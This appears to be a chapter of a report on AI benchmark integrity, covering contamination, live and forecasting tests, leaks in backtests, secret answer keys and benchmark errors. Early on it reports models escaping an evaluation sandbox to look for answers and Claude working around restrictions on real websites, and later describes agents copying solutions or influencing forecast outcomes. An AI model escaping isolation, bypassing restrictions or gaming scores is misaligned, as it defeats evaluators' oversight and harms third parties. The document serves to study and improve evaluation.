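Developers can also prepare for the format of a hidden test without seeing its questions. Claude Opus 5 made a large gain on ARC-AGI-3 after the format became public. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* suggests that Anthropic may have trained the model on similar puzzles, though nothing shows that it trained on the hidden ones. On Witness, another developer's private set of puzzle games, Opus 5 scored 43.4, statistically level with Fable 5's score. If that explanation is right, the ARC-AGI-3 score exaggerated how much the model had improved at unfamiliar games in general,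 even though the hidden set stayed secret.

Isolation can also fail. In July 2026, OpenAI models under evaluation left their isolated environment and entered Hugging Face's systems to look for answers, according to Axios' *Scoop*. An evaluator therefore has to test the barriers before running a capable agent, and watch for unauthorized connections while it runs.

Isolation also protects people outside the test. Anthropic reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some run by US government agencies. In most cases the model had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic considered the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

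While the suspension lasts, Anthropic's internal tests of web use must use saved pages or imitation websites. An imitation shop can show whether an agent orders the right product, and a mistaken order harms nobody. But its builders decide in advance what can go wrong, so it is a poor test of how the agent handles site behavior they did not expect.

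## Questions newer than the model

Cutting an agent off from the web doesn't stop it from using answers that its model memorised in training. To prevent that, an evaluator can ask about things that happened after the training data ended. Benchmark makers often call such tests "live", a word that covers both tests in which only the question is newer than the model and tests in which the answer does not exist yet when the model responds.

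Suppose that somebody had reported the calendar bug in 2026:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 31 March | The model's training data ends |
| 20 April | A user reports the bug |
| 27 April | The evaluator tests an agent on it |
| 4 May | The maintainers publish the repair |
| 1 June | The evaluator tests the agent again |

The model cannot have memorised the repair on either test date. An agent with web access can download it on 1 June, but on 27 April there is nothing to download, so the evaluator can safely give the agent the whole web. This makes the April test a prospective test, which the evaluator cannot score before 4 May. Neither date works for a later model whose training data runs to July, so both designs need a steady supply of new questions.

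### Benchmarks with dated questions

LiveCodeBench collects problems from the programming contest sites LeetCode, AtCoder and Codeforces and records when each one appeared, so an evaluator can limit a model's test to problems published after its training. Jain and colleagues introduced the benchmark in 2024 and found that a DeepSeek coding model did far worse on LeetCode problems from September 2023 onwards than on older ones. Its AtCoder scores were much steadier, which suggests that the model had memorised LeetCode solutions. LiveBench covers a wider range of subjects and adds questions based on recent maths competitions, research papers and news articles.

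SWE-rebench does this for real software bugs. AI Productivity's *SWE-rebench February Results* reports that the February 2026 edition used issues that users of 46 projects filed between 2 January and 1 March. The top six models scored around 80% on SWE-bench Verified, within 1.3 percentage points of one another, but were nearly six points apart on SWE-rebench. AI Productivity attributes the difference to contamination, and OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) also describes the older benchmark as increasingly contaminated. But harder problems can also spread scores out, so the wider gap does not prove that any particular model had memorised answers.

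Memorised answers are a problem for search agents even when they search. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) gave models four attempts at each BrowseComp question without any tools, and the best model got 44.5% of the questions right at least once. When agents could search, more than half of their queries started from their own guesses instead of something they had read. The researchers then left the search tool on but removed every document that supported the right answer. The models averaged 6.2%, compared with 26.1% without tools, so fruitless searching had led them away from correct answers they would otherwise have given.

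The same team built LiveBrowseComp, a set of 335 questions that each depend on at least one fact from the previous 90 days. Annotators started from databases of films, earthquakes, software flaws and similar records, and left out widely reported events. For each question, other people then looked for older pages that could replace all the recent ones, and discarded the question if they found any. They also discarded a question if any of three testers could solve it within 30 minutes.

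Without tools, all 11 models scored below 2% on the new questions. With tools they scored between 28.0% and 43.2%, compared with 51.4% to 77.3% on BrowseComp. The paper's abstract gives the drop as 25–40 points, but its results show drops of 14 to 36 points for individual models. People found the two sets about equally hard, solving 30% of the BrowseComp questions they tried and 31% of the new ones, so memory probably explains most of the models' drop. DeepSeek V3.2 lost the least and rose from last place to sixth.

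The questions are on Hugging Face, so an agent may still run into a copy. Models trained since the benchmark's release in May 2026 may also know some of the facts.

### Freezing the entries first

The K Prize, a coding contest on Kaggle, collects its questions only after entries close. Its founder, Konwinski (2024), offered $1 million to the first open-source system to solve more than 90% of them. Entries for the first round were due by 12 March 2025, according to TechCrunch's *A new AI coding challenge just published its first results*, and the organisers then built the test from GitHub issues raised after that date. In *K Prize round one closed; what's next*, Konwinski (2025) counted 616 teams.

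The organisers needed working repairs to score the entries, so the answers existed by the time the programs ran. The test was still blind because nobody could change a program after the deadline and the programs ran offline. An agent that needs the web would have to work on each issue while it was still open.

Digital Watch's *New benchmark exposes limits of current AI tools* reports that the contest's winner solved 7.5% of the problems. Scores on SWE-bench were far higher at the time, but contamination was not the only difference, because the contest allowed only open models and limited their computing power, which ruled out the strongest systems. The result is from mid-2025, so it is a poor guide to what current models can do.

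### Forecasting tests

In a forecasting test, an agent estimates the probability of an event that has not happened yet. The usual measure is the Brier score, (p − y)², where *p* is the forecast and *y* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 70% scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it does not.

The Forecasting Research Institute's ForecastBench sets 500 questions every two weeks. Half come from prediction markets and forecasting sites, and a program generates the rest from sources such as economic statistics, share prices and Wikipedia. According to ForecastBench (2025), the system checks for outcomes every night. It converts Brier scores to an index. Epoch AI explains that perfect forecasts score 100 on this index and an uninformed guess scores 50.

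In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. The best system, from Cassi AI, had outperformed them on market questions for the first time.

Entrants on that ranking also see the market's forecast, a price that is usually ten days old, which helps them a great deal without giving away the answer. In *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analyst calculates that an entrant who simply submitted that price would score 70.9 on market questions. The institute's own baseline models scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it, both less than copying it would have scored. Of 527 entries, 442 did significantly worse than the price. Cassi's system scored 76.6 and the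 superforecasters 75.6. A score on market questions is therefore hard to interpret without the score for copying the price.

FutureEval, run by the forecasting site Metaculus, compares bots with ten professional forecasters on the same questions. In the spring 2026 season, one question was how many cars Tesla would deliver in the first quarter. Bots had an hour and a half to answer each question, and Metaculus hid the professionals' forecasts so the bots could not copy them. It also chose a team of the ten best bots by their results on a separate set of questions, so a bot could not get onto the team through luck on the shared ones.

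For a yes/no question that resolves yes, the comparison score is 100 × ln(bots' probability ÷ professionals' probability). In the second quarter of 2025 the bot team averaged −20.0, roughly what it would get by saying 57% whenever the professionals said 70%. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports scores of −1.25 for spring 2026 and −0.26 for summer. The summer score is about what the bots would get by saying 69.8% when the professionals said 70%.

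The summer gap is far from statistically significant (p = 0.935). That p-value implies a standard error of about 3.2 points, so the bots could have been about six points worse or better. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot. A team of all 274 bots scored −12.1, much worse than the top ten.

### Why "forecasting" the past leaks

Waiting months for a score is impractical when developing a forecasting system, so many researchers use backtests, in which they ask a model to forecast events with known outcomes as if from an earlier date. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes several ways the outcomes leak to the model.

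The choice of questions can reveal the answers. In 2021 it was reasonable to ask whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100, an age she would have reached in 2026. A backtest in 2025 could include that question only because she had already died, so its inclusion revealed that the answer was no. At least 3.8% of the questions in one dataset and 10% in another had this flaw. Evaluators can avoid it by using only questions for which every possible answer could have been confirmed by the test date.

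Questions written afterwards from news reports have a related problem. News is mostly about things that happened, so the question itself can suggest that the answer is yes. For example, one question, which nobody would have thought to ask in October 2024, was whether a body would be found in a trash can on a particular block in Detroit early that November.

Search tools also leak later information, even with a date limit. Paleka and colleagues found a page dated January 2024 that mentioned Nihon Hidankyo's Nobel Peace Prize, which the committee announced that October. Websites update pages without changing the date, and sidebars show current headlines. A search for "wuhan" limited to before December 2018 prominently returned pages about the city's Institute of Virology. Those pages may be old, but today's search engine probably ranked them highly because of what happened later. Deleting pages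 with later information doesn't fix the ranking, so the safer remedy is to search a collection of pages saved at the time, with a search method that uses no later data.

A model's training data may also extend past its official cutoff. The August 2024 version of GPT-4o had a stated cutoff of October 2023 and responded that it had no information on when Joe Biden had met Xi Jinping that year. When the prompt gave its cutoff as November, it produced the correct date, 15 November. This could have been a guess, since newspapers in October had discussed a possible meeting. Paleka and colleagues consider a model's release date a safer limit.

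Telling a model to ignore what it learned later does not work either. According to *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026), models cannot reliably judge which of their knowledge is too recent. The paper's method splits a forecast's reasoning into separate claims, checks the date of each, and bases the final forecast only on those that pass.

Evaluators often look for leaks by comparing a model's scores before and after its cutoff, which can mislead. In *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, Zhang and Stadie (2026) scored five leading models only on ForecastBench questions that resolved at least 30 days after the models' cutoffs, so no model could have memorised an outcome. Four of the five still did significantly better on the earlier of these questions, a pattern evaluators usually read as a leak. The models' knowledge of the world had probably gone stale. LiveCodeBench's evidence against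 DeepSeek is stronger than a simple before-and-after comparison, because stale knowledge should have lowered its AtCoder scores too.

Even a faint memory can raise a score a lot. Zhang and Stadie model a leak as a pull from the honest forecast towards the outcome:

P = (1 − w) × honest forecast + w × outcome

Here *w* is how far the leak moves the forecast towards the true outcome, from 0 (no leak) to 1 (full memorisation). Suppose the forecast without a leak is 40% and the event happens. The Brier score is then 0.36, where lower is better. If *w* = 0.5, the forecast rises to 70% and the score falls to 0.09. A leak of 0.5 therefore produces three-quarters of the possible improvement, because the Brier score squares the error.

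Zhang and Stadie prove that an evaluator cannot determine the size of a leak from scores and outcomes alone, however many questions they use. The evaluator also needs outside information, such as the model's exact training cutoff. The model's knowledge should go stale gradually, but memorised outcomes stop at the cutoff, so a sudden jump in error there points to a leak.

A second model that cannot have seen any of the outcomes can also serve as a control. If the audited model's Brier score is 0.06 worse after its cutoff than before, and the control's is 0.04 worse over the same dates, leakage accounts for the remaining 0.02. This works only if both models lose accuracy at the same rate as their training data ages. Zhang and Stadie used this method and found a leak at one model's cutoff. They found no significant leak at the cutoffs they tested in five other models that had looked suspicious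 in the simple before-and-after comparison.

### Comparing scores from different months

Fresh questions make it hard to tell whether models have improved or the test has become easier. On ForecastBench, the superforecasters' index for market questions fell from 80.3 in April 2026 to 75.6 in August, even though their forecasts, made in July 2024, had not changed. Dominus traced the fall to the index's formula, which depends on the average difficulty of all the market questions so far. A benchmark's rules can also change. In February 2026, SWE-rebench replaced its limit of 80 steps per task with a limit on how much text the model could handle at once, so scores from January and March are not directly comparable.

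The simplest remedy is to run an old model again on the new questions. Suppose these are average Brier scores:

| | March questions | September questions |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.16 | not tested |
| Model B | 0.20 | 0.26 |
| Model C | not tested | 0.20 |

B has not changed, but its score is 0.06 worse in September, so the September questions were probably harder. C's raw score is worse than A's, but subtracting 0.06 to adjust for the difference gives 0.14, slightly better than A's.

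Statistical linking extends this to many forecasters and questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* describes a model that estimates one number for each forecaster's skill and one for each question's difficulty, using all the overlaps at once. ForecastBench uses this model for the questions it generates from data. For market questions on its main ranking, it uses the market's Brier score as the difficulty.

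Both remedies assume that B performs as well as it did in March. That is reasonable for coding problems, if the developer still offers the same version. But B's knowledge is now six months more out of date, which matters for forecasting questions. Part of the 0.06 may therefore come from B's decline, in which case the correction would overstate C's performance. ForecastBench limits this problem by excluding models more than a year past their cutoff from its difficulty estimates.

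Linking also assumes that a harder question raises every forecaster's error equally. Dominus found that when the market's error rose by one unit, the average forecaster's rose by only about two-thirds of a unit, so difficult questions can make forecasters look better than they are. Correcting for the mix of questions made almost no difference for the superforecasters.

Good Judgment, a company that sells human forecasts, objects in *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* that the people and the AI systems answered different questions in different years. The Forecasting Research Institute acknowledges that the comparison grows less reliable with time and planned a new human round for autumn 2026. Good Judgment replies in *Not So Fast* that after one more round the comparison would just start going out of date again. FutureEval avoids the problem by having professionals answer new questions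 every season, which is the better design if the organiser can afford it.

Even a fair comparison can reward luck, because one event may decide many questions. A forecaster who in September 2024 treated one candidate's victory in the US presidential election as certain would have had a good chance of topping a set of questions on American politics in 2025, and an equally good chance of failing badly. Paleka and colleagues recommend testing over several separate periods.

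### Slow answers and expensive questions

The K Prize published its first results about four months after its deadline. ForecastBench publishes early scores after about ten days, but a system joins the main ranking only after 50 days. Organisers can get results sooner by asking only about the near future, but a test of next month's events is weak evidence of how well a system can forecast the next five years.

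Fresh questions can also take a lot of expert time. First Proof (2026) tested five AI systems in early October on ten research problems in mathematics, and released the human solutions only afterwards. Thirty experts met for two days to grade the results. The best system solved nine of the ten problems, but ten are too few to distinguish systems of similar ability. Questions generated from databases need far less expert time, but they cover only what the databases record.

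A prospective test does not have to require a forecast, so it can also measure abilities that do not involve predicting events, as many do, including translation and programming. For example, evaluators can give an agent an open bug to repair, then run the maintainers' tests on the repair once those tests exist. However, the tests may reject a valid repair if the maintainers choose a different behaviour. An agent that returned 3 March for one month after 31 January would fail if the maintainers later settled on 28 February, although the bug report allowed both. Somebody would have to read the failed repairs to find any that were valid.

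Some questions never get an observable answer. Alexander (2026) writes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI systems now equal or beat the best people on ordinary forecasting questions, but that policymakers often want to compare what would happen with and without a policy, when only one of the two can happen. He reports that the Forecasting Research Institute is testing such questions on *Freeciv*, a strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved position, change one thing and play on. This gives answers about cause and effect, though only inside the game.

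### An agent that can change the outcome

Prospective tests assume that the entrant cannot influence the answer, but agents sometimes can. Suppose that on 27 April the evaluator asks an agent how likely the maintainers are to repair the calendar bug by 4 May. If the agent forecasts 60% and is right about the odds, its expected Brier score is 0.24. But if it can send the maintainers a finished repair, and this raises the chance to 95%, it can forecast 95% and expect a better score, about 0.05, without being any better at forecasting.

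The agent changed the outcome it was asked to predict. No answer leaked, because none existed yet, and the scorer correctly recorded that the repair arrived in time. The result is good for anyone who wanted the bug fixed, and people often make forecasts about their own actions. Manifold, one of the sites ForecastBench draws on, has questions such as "Will I go to the gym today?" But if the score is meant to show how well an agent predicts events it does not control, this result should not count.

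An evaluator can reduce the risk by choosing outcomes that an agent cannot easily affect, such as earthquakes or official inflation figures. The outcomes of ForecastBench's Wikipedia questions are easier to affect, because anyone can edit many Wikipedia pages. ForecastBench also scores unresolved market questions against the current crowd forecast, which an agent could shift by betting in a market with few traders.

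The evaluator can also let the agent read the web but block it from posting, sending messages or placing bets, and then check the transcript for attempts. The evaluator should keep the forecast hidden until the outcome is known, because people who see it may act on it and change the outcome. If the maintainers saw that a respected system gave them a 95% chance of fixing the bug by 4 May, they might hurry to meet that date.

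## Who holds the answer key, and who can check it

New questions are expensive to write, so most benchmark makers reuse the same ones for years and keep the answers secret. Whoever holds the answers decides who may see the questions, what counts as correct and which scores to publish. Outsiders have to take much of this on trust.

### The case for a secret key

The usual argument for secrecy has two premises and a conclusion:

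1. Once questions and answers are public, some systems will pick up the answers in training or find them during the test.
2. A system that has an answer can score without the skill that the test is meant to measure.
3. A benchmark's answers should therefore stay private.

There is plenty of evidence that public answers leak into training data. In February 2026, OpenAI had GPT-5 question models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google about the tasks in SWE-bench Verified. Over 15 exchanges per task, GPT-5 tried different ways of getting each model to repeat what it had memorized. For at least some tasks, all three models reproduced the original fix or exact details of the task description.

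Leaked answers do not always inflate a score, but that is a weak argument for publishing the answers, because nobody can tell from the score alone which points came from leaks.

That conclusion doesn't hold for every test, though, because some have no answers to hide. Epoch AI, a research group that runs benchmarks, has built one from 68 problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős that were still unsolved in August 2026. An AI system must write a proof or disproof in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. This approach works only where a program can check an answer without a reference answer, and once someone publishes a proof, anyone can copy it.

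Keeping the answer key secret can also fail, since scores reveal part of the key and developers may receive the questions when their models take the test. Secrecy is still the obvious choice for a benchmark with known answers that people want to reuse.

### The case for an open key

Critics of secrecy worry more about mistakes in the answer key than about leaks. Any large key probably contains mistakes, and outsiders cannot find them without seeing the questions. The keeper can, but it has put money and reputation into the benchmark and may depend on a company whose models it tests. *Every benchmark is broken* recommends treating benchmarks like open-source software. Nobody expects such software to be free of bugs at release, and anyone can report a bug or submit a fix.

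Outsiders find errors when they can inspect a benchmark. In 2025 FutureHouse, a non-profit research laboratory, estimated that about 29% of the chemistry and biology questions it examined in Humanity's Last Exam had answers that conflicted with published research. The exam's makers, the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, have since released HLE-Diamond, a refined version with 1,000 questions. ForkLog's *Errors Found in OpenAI's Blockchain Benchmark* reports that a similar audit by the security company OpenZeppelin found mistakes and contaminated data in EVMbench, OpenAI's test of whether agents can find, fix and exploit flaws in blockchain programs.

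Mistakes in an answer key do more damage when the key has also leaked. Suppose the makers of the calendar benchmark had mistyped a date, so that the key gave 29 April as one month after 31 March. An agent that fixed the bug correctly would return 30 April and fail, while one that had memorised the key would pass.

The best reply to the critics is that checking a key in public makes the questions unreliable for testing later models, which may have seen both the questions and the corrections. A keeper can instead pay reviewers to check the key in private, but keepers may not look hard enough or report what they find.

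### Who had access to FrontierMath

In November 2024, Epoch AI announced FrontierMath, a set of very hard, almost entirely unpublished mathematics problems. Miller (2026) reports in *Epoch AI Revises FrontierMath Benchmark After Identifying Errors* that more than 60 mathematicians contributed to it. Many of them did not know that an AI company was paying for the work.

Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems, owned them and had access to nearly all the solutions. Epoch needed OpenAI's permission to reveal the company's involvement, and received it only shortly before OpenAI announced its o3 model in December 2024. Epoch then disclosed the funding, but did not explain who owned the problems or had access to them until January 2025, after contributors and researchers had raised concerns.

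By then OpenAI had announced that o3 solved more than 25% of the problems, while most rival models solved about 2%. In a reply to the post *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, Epoch wrote that OpenAI had agreed not to train on the problems, but only verbally. Epoch's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, believed the result, but he would not vouch for it until Epoch had tested o3 on a holdout set, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*.

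That set was to have 50 problems, and OpenAI would receive the questions but not the solutions. The economist Paul Romer, in *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech*, called this an illusion. If Epoch could pay mathematicians to solve the problems, so could OpenAI, and other developers could not see the questions without OpenAI's consent. He also argued that a technology company can profit from a lie even if it is later exposed, because by then the company may have beaten its competitors.

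Romer's objection to the holdout was sound, but he wrongly predicted that OpenAI would never let Epoch test o3 independently. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's o3* reports that Epoch released its results on 18 April 2025 and that o3 had done worse than OpenAI originally stated. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* suggests that OpenAI may have used better tools or more computing power. It also notes that OpenAI tested o3 on an earlier set of 180 problems, whereas Epoch used 290, so the lower score does not show that OpenAI lied.

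Epoch did better with Tier 4, an extension containing the hardest problems. OpenAI has 28 of the tier's 48 private problems, and Epoch withholds both the questions and the solutions for the other 20. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that, across two runs, OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro solved five of the 20 withheld problems (25%) and three of the 28 OpenAI has (11%) at least once. If OpenAI had trained on its copy, one would expect the model to do better on the problems OpenAI has. But if the two groups were equally hard, a split at least this uneven would arise by chance about a quarter of the time, so the result cannot rule out a small advantage.

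Developers also seem to report their scores fairly honestly on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Epoch AI measured 84.8% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, compared with the developer's reported 86.4%, and 70.7% for Qwen 3, compared with a reported 71.1%. Both gaps are within the margin of error. However, outside researchers have access to GPQA, so a developer that exaggerated its score would expect somebody to notice. The risk of being caught is lower when only the developer has the benchmark.

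### How many of the problems were wrong

Errors turned out to be FrontierMath's larger problem. In May 2026, Epoch AI announced on its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. According to *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, Epoch released a new version on 12 June that corrected 135 problems and removed 12, together 42% of the original 350. The benchmark now has 338 problems, of which 12 are public, and OpenAI still has exclusive access to some of the rest.

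Some of these errors had probably been there since 2024, and developers and journalists had been quoting the scores in the meantime. Most outsiders could have checked only the dozen public problems. To its credit, Epoch found the errors itself and published the total, although this made its earlier scores look less reliable.

OpenAI found errors on a similar scale in two public coding benchmarks. It created SWE-bench Verified in 2024 by having three engineers check each of 1,699 tasks from an older benchmark and keeping 500. In February 2026 it stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified. Besides the leaks, it had found serious faults in 59.4% of 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. Many tests required a detail that the task never mentioned. For example, one repair had to include a function called "get_annotation", so a working repair that gave the function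 a different name failed.

OpenAI had picked tasks that were hard for o3, so the 59.4% does not apply to the whole benchmark. It amounts to 82 of the 500 tasks, or 16%. An agent that failed only these tasks would score about 84%, and the best models had already reached 80.9%. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, which was one of the first signs that it had learned some answers in training.

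OpenAI recommended Scale AI's SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement. The benchmark has a public split of 731 tasks and further private tasks. OpenAI then audited the public split too, and published the results on 8 July 2026, according to The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests*.

OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes two reviews of 286 tasks that an automatic filter had flagged. In one, AI agents investigated each task several times, running the tests and reading the surrounding code, and a researcher made the final decision. This review found 200 tasks broken, or 27.4% of the split. In the other, five software engineers reviewed each task, and they judged 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI settled on about 30% and withdrew its recommendation. The true figure may be higher, since neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter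 had passed.

The best models were passing 80.3% of the public tasks by then, or about 587. If the engineers were right, only 482 tasks were sound, so at least 105 of those passes came from broken ones. Some broken tasks have tests that accept an incomplete repair, while others require details that an agent could only guess or already know. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the testing company Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' version histories.

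### Would the private tasks have been any better?

OpenAI audited only the public part of SWE-Bench Pro. The private tasks also come from changes programmers made to real software, so their tests probably have similar faults, but outsiders cannot count them. The closest evidence comes from FrontierMath, whose private problems were at least as faulty as the public tasks in other benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Access | Who looked for errors | Share found faulty |
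|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | Almost all private | Epoch AI, its maker | 42% of 350 problems |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Public split | OpenAI | About 30% of 731 tasks |
| SWE-bench Verified | Public | OpenAI, its maker | 59.4% of 138 tasks that o3 found hard |
| Humanity's Last Exam, chemistry and biology | Public | FutureHouse | About 29% of the questions examined |

The percentages are not directly comparable, because Epoch counted every problem it corrected or removed, while OpenAI counted only tasks it considered broken. But the percentages do not support the idea that private benchmarks tend to be of higher quality.

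Errors also make it harder to detect leaks by comparing public and private scores. When Scale AI released SWE-Bench Pro in 2025, it reported that GPT-5 solved 23.1% of the public tasks but 14.9% of a private set taken from companies' own code. Claude Opus 4.1 dropped from 22.7% to 17.8%. The private scores may be lower because the models' training data included some of the public code, because companies' code is harder to work with, or because the private tests reject more correct repairs. An outsider who cannot read the private tasks cannot tell which of these explanations apply.

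### Unpublished scores on Chatbot Arena

A keeper can also mislead people by withholding scores. Chatbot Arena has no answer key. Visitors write a prompt, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one, and the site turns the votes into ratings. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) analysed about two million of these contests and found that some companies had privately tested many versions of a model before choosing one to release. Meta tested the most, with 27 versions before Llama 4. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, which enters its own models in the Arena.

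To show how luck alone can raise the best of several scores, the researchers entered the same model twice under different names. One copy was rated 1,069 and the other 1,052, with four other models between them. Two different versions of a larger model were rated 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models between them.

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* correctly says that the gap between the identical copies was within the margin of error. But a company that publishes the higher of two ratings benefits from this kind of luck. If the margins given for the copies are 95% intervals, each rating has a standard error of about 11 points. The highest-rated of 27 equally good versions would then look a little over 20 points better than it was.

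LMArena has a stronger case about the size of the effect. Singh and colleagues report two results from their simulation, a gain of about 100 points from testing ten versions and a gain of about 50 from testing twenty. LMArena objects that the gain depends on how much the simulated versions varied, which the researchers chose. Its own estimate is 11 points after 50 versions and 3,000 votes, and the gain shrinks as people vote on the released model. Combining 2,000 lucky votes with 2,000 new ones removes about half of the gain that came from luck. For companies that had tested more than ten versions at once, LMArena promised to mark the rating as provisional until it had 2,000 new votes.

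This would deal with inflated ratings but not missing ones. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, objected that the unpublished scores would have helped people judge how well each company was doing. LMArena answers that its rules, public since March 2024, let any developer test privately, and that it publishes scores only for models the public can use. Singh and colleagues want every score published permanently and private tests limited, for example to three versions at a time. Publishing every score would help more than the limit, because readers could then allow for the number of attempts themselves.

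Private testing also gives companies more of the visitors' prompts. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of the site's data, while 83 models with public weights together received less than a third. When they raised the share of Chatbot Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70% in an experiment, its win rate on ArenaHard, a fixed test with similar prompts, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. LMArena points out that a language model judges ArenaHard, so the gain might not carry over to human votes.

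### Independent keepers and outside reviewers

Ideally, whoever keeps a benchmark would neither build models nor need permission from anyone who does. CASP similarly bars assessors from competing in the parts they judge. Epoch's contract with OpenAI fell short of this ideal because OpenAI could decide when Epoch revealed OpenAI's role and who else saw the problems.

Taking a developer's money does less harm if the terms are public and the developer cannot suppress the result. In 2025 xAI paid Epoch AI to test Grok 4. Epoch disclosed the payment, signed no confidentiality agreement and published a score of 2% on Tier 4.

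Government institutes can also hold the answer key. NIST keeps unreleased data for its evaluation programme, and CAISI tests agents on its own version of CVE-Bench. These institutes don't sell models, but a government may want its own country's companies to do well. The public also cannot inspect the tasks. Outsiders know about the loopholes in CAISI's version of CVE-Bench because CAISI searched its own records and published what it found.

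Whoever holds the answer key can also let outside reviewers read the questions without publishing them. In October, *The Epoch Brief* (Stewart, 2026) announced Benchmark Reviews, in which Epoch AI audits AI benchmarks and rates their quality. Epoch's *SWE-bench Verified* page now carries the label "Flawed". Somebody else would have to review FrontierMath, because Epoch made it.

AI can do much of the reading needed to check a benchmark. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (Wang, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026) presents a system in which agents examine one task at a time for missing instructions, hidden dependencies on the test environment and poor grading. If the benchmark is private, its keeper would have to run the auditing model where the model's developer could not store the questions.

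### Committing to a key in advance

A keeper can prove that it did not change the answers after seeing the scores, without revealing them beforehand. It does this with a cryptographic hash function such as SHA-256, which turns any file into a string of 64 characters. The same file always produces the same string, and changing a single character in the file produces a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same string. The makers of the calendar benchmark could use it as follows:

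1. They put each test in a separate file, together with a long random number.
2. They compute the hash of each file and publish the hashes before anyone takes the test.
3. When they retire a test, they publish its file, including the random number.
4. Anyone can hash the file and check that the result matches the string published earlier.

The random number stops people from guessing short answers. Without it, an entrant who knew the file format could hash one version with 28 February and another with 3 March, and see which string matched.

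Hashes would also make corrections easier to follow. If Epoch had published a hash of each FrontierMath problem in 2024 and again in June 2026, outsiders could have seen which problems had changed without being able to read them. But a hash cannot show whether an answer is correct or who else has a copy, so hashes would not have revealed OpenAI's access to the solutions.

### Releasing a sample or retiring old questions

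Keepers often compromise by releasing a sample of the questions and hiding the rest, as FrontierMath does with its 12 public problems. If the keeper picks the best questions, the sample is poor evidence of the quality of the whole set. A fairer method is to publish a hash of every question first, then reveal the questions that a public lottery selects.

If 42% of the questions in a large set are faulty, a random sample of ten will include at least one faulty question with probability 1 − 0.58¹⁰, or 99.6%. If only 5% are faulty, the probability falls to 40%. So a small sample is enough to expose a very bad key, but it will often miss the errors in a key that has only a few.

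A keeper can eventually release everything. First Proof writes new problems for each round and then publishes them with the human and AI solutions, the reviewers' reports and the system logs. Anyone can then check the grading, and the next round, planned for January 2027, does not depend on the old problems.

A larger benchmark could retire its questions gradually. With 300 questions and 100 replacements a year, each question would count for three years, and outsiders could check it for errors after that at the latest. Replacing questions faster would let outsiders find errors sooner but would cost more. The keeper should also save the models' answers so that it can correct old scores. In January 2026, Epoch AI found a fault in how it graded one Tier 4 problem, and could regrade the saved answers without rerunning the models. In another problem, the question itself was wrong, so Epoch had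 to rerun the strongest models on the corrected version.

### Audit trails

Ganhotra (2026) proposes in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* that every published ranking should come with an audit trail. The trail would report how people reviewed the benchmark and what they removed, which unstated requirements the tests enforce, and what the makers did to prevent leaks. If part of the benchmark is cleaner than the rest, the trail would also include a separate score for that part.

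Keepers could publish much of this even for a secret benchmark, but developers often do not. Ganhotra gives the example of OpenAI, which reported a score of 73.1% for GPT-5.5 on an internal coding benchmark but gave no information about the tasks or how anyone had checked them.

To let others verify a particular judgment, an auditor has to keep more records. Shao and colleagues save the agent's actions, the submitted files and their hashes, and the grader's output, so that someone else can repeat the analysis on the same run.

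Audits can be wrong too. Li, Fan and Zhuang argue in *Auditing the Audit* (2026) that technical choices readers never see can produce an audit's conclusion. OpenAI's two reviews of SWE-Bench Pro differed by 49 tasks, and as Ganhotra points out, OpenAI did not publish its verdict on each task. OpenAI also competes on the benchmark, so outsiders have good reason to ask whether the tasks it rejected had favoured its rivals. The tasks are already public, so OpenAI could release the verdicts without leaking anything.
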